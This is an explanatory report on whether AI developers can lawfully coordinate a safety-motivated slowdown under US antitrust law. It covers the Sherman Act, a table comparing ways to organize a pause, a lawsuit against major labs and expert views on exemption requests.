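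Companies may want a slowdown both because they are frightened and because they would profit from it, so their financial interest doesn't show that the danger is invented. Their actions are better evidence of their motives than their essays are. Siegler reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back and that OpenAI had paused some development, without any formal agreement. OpenAI halted the rollout of another model the day before the accord. These delays partly answer Sacks's challenge, although Siegler noted that a shortage of computing power or a wish to cut costs could also explain them.

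Governments can make the proposed limits less profitable for the companies that support them. They could set the limit themselves, auction any licenses, tax the higher profits and let smaller developers use public testing centers. If the companies still supported a limit on those terms, it would be harder to say they wanted it only for the money.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause might be one of these, because developers would be agreeing not to make and release products.

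Safety may not be a defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978, an association of engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently because a catastrophe would harm people who never bought anything from the developers, but companies couldn't count on that.

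He compares ways to organize a pause, based on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work on similar models after one model fails a safety test.

| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk | How well it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer, on its own | Low, because there is no agreement | Poorly, since each may doubt that the others will stop |
| An auditor with which each developer has a separate contract | Medium, because one developer's failed test stops another's work | Better, if the auditor can see everyone's research |
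| The developers, by promising each other | High, because it looks like a limit on output | Better, if they can detect and punish cheating |
| A law that orders them to stop | Low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy | Best, where the government can enforce it |

The features that make a private agreement work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, also help to prove in court that it exists. A developer that loses an antitrust suit can owe three times the damage, and state prosecutors can sue even if the federal government has decided not to. Regulators judge each merger by its likely effect on competition, so two developers might lawfully merge even when they couldn't lawfully agree to slow down.

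Developers already face this legal danger. By September 21, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiff in such a case has to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public statements in favor of the same idea aren't enough by themselves.

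AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse but proposed a way to hold safety talks without an exemption.

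Most antitrust experts seem to think that developers who agree to slow down for safety don't need a broad exemption from antitrust law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and almost nobody wanted Congress to pass an exemption. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but that the antitrust agencies should explain how they would apply it. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask for an opinion, though one expert stressed that the answers would have to be prompt. The same expert pointed out that industries have often used safety standards as cover for restricting competition.

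The panel's answer suits joint testing or shared security standards better than a pause. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before acting on safety. But a favorable opinion from the Justice Department wouldn't stop a state or a customer from suing over an agreement to delay products.

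To put a real limit on speed, Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop at defined levels of danger. American antitrust law allows companies to lobby for such a law together. Unlike a private agreement, the law would also bind developers that didn't want to join, including newcomers. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.
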